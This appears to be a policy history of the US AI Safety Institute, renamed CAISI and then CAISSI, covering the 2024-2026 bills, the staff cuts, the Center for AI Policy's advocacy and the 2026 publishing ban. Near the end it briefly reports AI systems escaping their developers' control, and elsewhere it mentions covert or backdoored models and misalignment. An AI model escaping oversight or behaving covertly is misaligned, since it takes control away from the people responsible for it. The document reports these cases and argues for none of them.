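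A 2026 House draft would establish CAISI in law, but it would also override state laws on the development of AI models for three years. A safety group complained that the plan did too little to counter the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Someone who shares CAIP's doubts about voluntary standards might not think a legally secure testing office is worth three years without binding state rules, unless the federal rules in the same bill were strong enough to replace them.

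### What happened to the bills

The 2024 bills each cleared a committee but went no further. Their supporters hoped to attach the Senate bill to must-pass legislation, but it failed to get into the annual defense policy bill after a few Senate Republicans, including Ted Cruz of Texas, pushed back, according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill*. Little time was left on the calendar, and the broad coalition of October could not overcome their opposition. Both bills expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

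Young and Cantwell reintroduced the Future of AI Innovation Act in February 2026, replacing AISI with CAISI. The center would still develop voluntary standards and benchmarks with industry, and the bill again included testbeds at the national laboratories and a coalition of allied countries. Young presented the bill as a way to support American values and innovation. CAIP's 2024 objection also applies to this version.

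The House produced several proposals of its own, including an Obernolte bill that would write CAISI into law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The Science Committee voted unanimously for the bill on June 25, 2026. It would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 through 2032. Obernolte called that "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but he withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew what the center needed, Roll Call reported. He also withdrew an amendment to lift the cap on how many technical experts the center could hire. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported more funding but wanted to settle the amount later.

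The $100 million figure had already appeared in the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on June 4. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) says the draft would "appropriate" this sum each year from 2027 to 2029. FedScoop says "authorized," which is almost certainly the right word. The sum is ten times CAISI's 2026 appropriation, but Congress may never provide it.

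This draft came closer than the 2024 bills to CAIP's two-step position. It would have CAISI write voluntary standards, but also require large frontier developers to make and follow plans for managing risk before releasing new models, and to report critical safety incidents to CAISI. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* places CAISI and the rules for frontier developers in the same title. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reported that many observers thought the draft unlikely to pass because parts of industry and various members of Congress opposed it.

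Its sponsors then moved some of the frontier rules into a smaller bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits and transparency reports (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, July 23, 2026). The mechanism resembles CAIP's 2025 model. The government would license private verification organizations, and each very large frontier developer would have to hire one and give it full access to the developer's records (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the model to a cabinet secretary, who could consider an emergency order. CAIP wanted developers to get government approval before releasing a model, whereas an emergency order depends on someone recognizing the danger in time.

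Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, pressed in August for a committee vote on the FRONTIER Act in September. He also wanted to add language on containing AI systems after an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, according to Kelley (2026) in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*.

Two further proposals would give the office a legal basis. The *American Leadership in AI Act*, U.S. House bill 8516, has a subtitle on CAISI. A proposal from Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office would create a Federal AI Safety Institute at NIST, with voluntary agreements and unclassified evaluations much like AISI's. The institute would also have to send Congress recommendations on AI oversight every year.

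| Measure | What it would do | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|
| Future of AI Innovation Act (2024) | Authorize AISI's work | Senate committee, July 2024; expired |
| AI Advancement and Reliability Act (2024) | Authorize AISI's work | House committee, 2024; expired |
| Future of AI Innovation Act (2026) | Authorize CAISI's voluntary work | Reintroduced, February 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | Establish CAISI and regulate frontier developers | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
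| Obernolte's CAISI bill | Establish and rename CAISI | House committee, June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Require private audits of the largest developers | Introduced, July 2026 |

By early December 2026, Congress had passed none of them. Separate talks on an AI safety bill between Cruz, who now chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were stalled in late September. Cruz told Everett and Gold (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026) that any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election.

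Cantwell has since gone beyond the 2024 bill with six principles for governing frontier AI and addressing catastrophic risks, which she released on October 7 in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) highlights the government's proposed role in testing. The principles are not law, however, and any pending bill not enacted before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will expire as the 2024 bills did.

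## The 2025 staff cuts and the new name

On November 7, 2024, the day it called on Congress to authorize AISI, CAIP published *The AI Safety Landscape Under a New Donald Trump Administration* (2024). CAIP expected Trump to "radically scale back" the executive branch's work on best practices for AI companies. Trump had promised to repeal Biden's AI order. CAIP warned that repeal "could disrupt or even eliminate" AISI's pre-deployment testing, depending on what replaced the order, and that companies' voluntary commitments might become the main form of oversight.

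The forecast about testing was so hedged that it was unlikely to be wrong. It also focused on the executive order, which AISI outlived. The first serious threat to the institute came from a government-wide effort to dismiss recently hired workers.

CAIP saw one possible ally near Trump, Elon Musk. Most of the president-elect's supporters in the technology industry wanted little regulation, but Musk had endorsed a California bill that would have required safety testing for the largest AI systems. CAIP also noted that Musk was eager to slash federal spending. By February 2025, his eagerness to cut spending was affecting AISI more than his views on testing.

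### Planned and actual dismissals

New federal employees usually spend about a year on probation, when an agency can dismiss them more easily than permanent staff. In early 2025, the administration was removing probationary employees across the government, an effort led by Musk's cost-cutting team, DOGE. AISI was very vulnerable to these cuts because it was so new. Meyer (2025) reported in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency* that most of its staff were still on probation. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, had announced her departure two weeks earlier.

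On February 19, Axios' *NIST prepares to cut AI Safety Institute, CHIPS staff* reported planned cuts of 497 people across NIST, including 74 postdoctoral researchers and more than half of the staff working on semiconductor subsidies under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. Axios described AISI as "gutted." Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) reported that some employees had received verbal notice but that, according to some of its sources, officials had not yet decided how many people to cut.

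CAIP responded the same day. In *CAIP Responds to Reported Mass Layoffs at NIST's AI Safety Institute* (2025), Green-Lowe argued that a rule aimed at recent hires would do unusual damage at NIST because the government had only just begun serious work on AI safety, so most of its experts on catastrophic risk had recently come from the private sector. Dismissing them would deprive the country of its "eyes and ears" on nuclear and biological dangers, while "the savings would be trivial."

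Green-Lowe asked for exceptions to the wider cuts rather than attacking them. In its statement, the center reminded Musk of his recent $97 billion bid for OpenAI, which he had said would return the company to a focus on safety. The center also asked Howard Lutnick, whom the Senate had confirmed as commerce secretary the day before, to explain publicly how he would protect the department's work on AI. This request was sensible because Lutnick had praised NIST's AI scientists at his confirmation hearing.

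The actual cuts were much smaller. On March 3, the Commerce Department dismissed 73 probationary employees at NIST, about 15 percent of the number Axios first reported and 2 percent of the agency's roughly 3,400 staff. Of the 73, 42 worked in the CHIPS offices and none were technical staff, according to Axios (2025). Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025) gives the same totals. Neither outlet gives a separate figure for AISI, but a later Axios article, *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership*, describes it as "narrowly dodging major DOGE cuts." AISI may have lost a few administrators in March, but apparently none of the experts CAIP worried about.

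CAIP's statement still holds up fairly well. Green-Lowe wrote "if confirmed" and "potential gutting," which suited a plan that officials had not settled. The point about recent hires was accurate. So was the point about savings at AISI, because the institute's spending limit was less than 1 percent of NIST's budget. Dismissing almost 500 people across NIST, about one employee in seven, would have saved much more, but CAIP was not discussing that saving.

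Calling AISI "the only office protecting us against catastrophe" was an exaggeration, since other agencies were responsible for nuclear risk and classified cyber testing. But AISI was the main office for unclassified testing with AI companies, which was reason enough to keep its staff.

Nobody has explained publicly why the larger cut did not happen. A federal court in California had meanwhile ruled that the government's personnel office lacked the authority to order agencies to fire people, but the ruling concerned other agencies. Former Commerce officials, the Center for Democracy and Technology and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) had also objected to the cuts. CAIP's appeal may have helped, but there is no evidence that Musk or Lutnick acted on it.

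The basis in law that CAIP demanded would have made AISI harder to abolish, but it would not by itself have protected employees on probation. Congress had created and funded the CHIPS program by statute, yet the program's offices lost more people in the dismissals than the rest of NIST combined.

### CAIP's advice for the AI Action Plan

Eight days after the dismissals, CAIP had a chance to tell the White House what it wanted most. The Office of Science and Technology Policy had asked the public what to include in Trump's forthcoming AI Action Plan. In the executive summary of its reply, the Center for AI Policy's *Response to OSTP RFI* (2025), CAIP called third-party national security audits of advanced AI "the number one priority." It then made five further recommendations:

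- collect data on cyber incidents by recognizing frontier AI as essential infrastructure;
- speed up the National Science Foundation's research on explaining how AI systems reach their outputs;
- hire more field agents to enforce export controls on AI chips;
- insist that frontier developers take part in emergency planning;
- protect civilians against drone attacks.

Neither the summary nor the Center for AI Policy's March 12 press release, *CAIP Calls for Mandatory National Security Audits* (2025), mentions AISI. The press release makes clear that the audits would be compulsory.

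This was largely consistent with CAIP's earlier position, because it had always put binding rules first. CAIP was also still interested in AISI, and commented on the misuse guidelines a week later. The emphasis on national security also suited an administration that disliked the word "safety."

Still, the summary does not explain how AISI's tests would fit with the audits. CAIP did not explain this either when it announced its revised model legislation in April. Explaining it would have given the White House a reason to protect the staff CAIP had defended in February.

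### From AISI to CAISI

By then, several people wanted to rename the institute. According to Axios, Representative Jay Obernolte had said in early February that he would reintroduce a bill to call it the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability. Britain had just renamed its own AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The administration first considered the name Center for AI Safety and Leadership, but the final name left out "Safety." An early draft of the press release gave the office largely the same responsibilities as before.

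Lutnick announced the final name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), on June 3, 2025. The table compares CAISI's duties, listed in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), with those AISI received in the 2023 announcement and the October 2024 memorandum.

| Area | AISI | CAISI in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | Voluntary guidance | Voluntary guidance, with an emphasis on security |
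| Work with developers | Voluntary testing before and after release | Voluntary agreements; no mention of when testing happens |
| Risks to test for | Cyber, biological, chemical, system autonomy | "Demonstrable risks, such as" cyber, biological and chemical |
| AI-generated content | Ways to authenticate it | Not mentioned |
| Foreign AI | No specific task | Assess adversaries' models, their adoption, and possible backdoors or foreign influence |
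| International work | Cooperation with other institutes | Resist "burdensome" foreign regulation and seek US dominance of standards |

CAISI stayed inside NIST and remained industry's main contact for testing. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) described the change as more attention to the potential of commercial AI, alongside continued evaluation of safety and vulnerabilities.

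For someone with CAIP's concerns, the most important change was probably that system autonomy was dropped. The words "such as" still allow CAISI to test whether a model can act without human direction, but "demonstrable" favors dangers that testers can already show over ones that might come with more capable systems. The statement directs CAISI to look for "covert, malicious behavior" only in adversaries' AI. An American model could also behave covertly if its training went wrong, and CAIP had asked AISI for guidance on this problem, called misalignment, in March.

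Lutnick's main reason for the change was that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security." He said innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards." This was wrong about AISI, whose standards were voluntary and had never limited anyone. In his next sentence, Lutnick promised that AI systems would remain "secure to our national security standards." Paulo Carvao (2025), a commentator on AI policy, called this language "somewhat contradictory" the next day.

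ARI welcomed the announcement. In the statement MacKenzie published, its president, Brad Carson, called it "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name." He said the focus on model evaluation and security showed that the administration knew innovation and security "must go hand in hand," and he asked lawmakers to give CAISI enough resources and authority.

Carvao first reacted mildly, describing a shift in emphasis from safety to "secure innovation." A month later, in a July 3 opinion piece, Carvao (2025) was much more critical. He wrote that the one-letter change from AISI to CAISI marked a turn from long-term risk and public accountability toward an approach that put innovation, speed and global competitiveness "above all."

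Carson and Carvao were both describing something real. Carson's view fits the list of duties, most of which CAISI inherited, and Carvao's fits the additions and Lutnick's explanation. ARI also had a practical reason to be generous, because it wanted the administration and a Republican Congress to fund the office. Carvao's "above all" went too far for June 2025, when CAISI had hardly begun work, but the center's later description of itself supports him. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for CAISI:

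- supporting the adoption of AI across the US economy;
- shaping international conditions to favor American AI;
- tracking competition with China;
- supporting secure deployment;
- protecting American AI from adversaries.

### Why CAIP did not respond

CAIP appears to have published nothing about the new name, whether in its press releases, its newsletter or Green-Lowe's posts. It is therefore unclear whether the group approved of the continued testing or objected to the missing duties.

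The most likely reason for the silence is that CAIP was closing. In his fundraising appeal that spring, Green-Lowe wrote that the group would have to shut down unless it received more money within 30 days. It had reached its full staff of ten only in January. Kraus announced in *AI Policy Weekly #77*, the last issue of CAIP's newsletter, that the group was "shuttering operations due to a lack of funding." The issue has no date, but its most recent news, including Nvidia's quarterly revenue, is from late May 2025. CAIP therefore finished its "last normal week" around the end of May or start of June, within days of Lutnick's announcement.

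Kraus left open a small chance that new donations would revive the group, but by September a former employee had written that CAIP "is no more." The essay, *And the need for more AIS advocacy work* ("AIS" means AI safety), blames both CAIP and its potential funders. CAIP hired too quickly and put some people in jobs that did not suit them, and disagreements over direction contributed to the early departure of two founding team members. Funders set a very high bar for advocacy and generally preferred research. CAIP's tax status made fundraising even harder, because donations to it were not tax-deductible and many foundations could not give to it.

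A former employee has an obvious reason to blame the funders. But the essay also reports that several people familiar with AI safety funding pointed mainly to CAIP's own shortcomings, and that this changed the writer's mind somewhat. The writer also said "we don't really know" whether CAIP's work had made a difference.

### Testing after the change

CAIP's most pessimistic possibility, the end of pre-deployment testing, did not happen. CAISI renegotiated its earlier agreements with developers to match Lutnick's directives, and in spring 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Musk's xAI, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The new agreements explicitly cover testing before release. CAISI therefore formally had access to more companies' models than AISI ever did.

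What CAISI did with that access is less clear. Two of its main public assessments in 2026 were of Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Both are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, so CAISI did not need the developers' cooperation. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model was probably the most capable open-weight system at its release. Its overall abilities were similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was about six months older, and its safeguards were mixed.

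This work is useful and fits the duties Lutnick added. But the public learns little from it about upcoming American models, the kind AISI examined in its two 2024 evaluations.

### The order to stop publishing

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security. Senator Ted Budd (2026), a North Carolina Republican, noted in a letter that it gave prominent roles to the Treasury Secretary and the director of the National Security Agency. An earlier draft would have allowed 90 days to review models before their wider release, but the final order shortened the review period. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes signs of a struggle within the administration over which agencies would lead.

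CAISI seems to have been on the losing side. That month, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its reports. According to Gizmodo's summary of the story, CAISI would keep testing models internally and working with other agencies. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

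Budd wrote to Cairncross and the White House science director on June 26, the day after a House committee voted to write CAISI into law. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) presents publication as a way to keep America's competitive edge. In August, Representative Ro Khanna (2026), a California Democrat, asked the Commerce Department to justify the reported block on assessments and the removal of documents about CAISI's testing agreements. He also asked why the White House had "abruptly ousted" two directors, Collin Burns and Chris Fall.

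The two departures may have been different. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April. Fall took over and resigned in July after three months, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026). CAISI had lost two directors in about the time AISI had needed to hire its senior staff.

The publishing ban was partial, at least at first. NIST (2026) released the GLM-5.2 assessment on July 17, weeks after the reported order. Perhaps officials made an exception for a Chinese model, or the order was narrower than the press reported. Khanna complained in August that CAISI was refusing to publish findings on content manipulation by Chinese AI, which suggests that Chinese models did not get a general exemption.

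### A third name

By late October 2026, the office had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the name does not mean that the office now studies only machines more capable than people. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists duties almost identical in wording to those of June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI."

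On October 28, Scale AI released DualChem, the first benchmark from the partnership it began with the office in February 2025. The government chose chemistry as the subject, and the benchmark contains 600 questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 frontier models and reported that they usually answered questions even when they recognized them as potentially dangerous, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

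An Associated Press report of November 8, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), found that CAISSI had stopped publishing its research and still had no permanent director, with the head of NIST filling in. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said the White House had recently asked CAISSI's leaders to report informally to one of its offices. Critics feared that political staff could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry, while others thought being closer to the president might bring the center more influence and money.

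As of December, NIST lists draft CAISI guidance on measuring how much AI improves a person's ability to do a task, with comments open until February 22, 2027. It also lists key practices for responding to incidents during AI training and testing, so "stopped publishing" is too broad. These documents explain how to test models and handle incidents, but an outsider would need the results of tests on particular models to judge whether a release was safe.

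CAIP's warnings proved partly right. It correctly warned that officials could change the office's work without Congress, but it had expected the danger to come from the Commerce Department, and the reported orders came from the White House. It had also worried mainly about losing the tests and the testers. CAISI kept testing, but the public could see much less of the results. Unpublished tests can still help a developer fix a model or alert another agency to a problem, but outsiders cannot check whether the tests were demanding or whether anyone acted on the results.

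The November 2024 forecast has held up best on companies overseeing themselves. In September 2026, after reports of AI systems escaping their developers' control, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. At the time of the Associated Press report, the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance.
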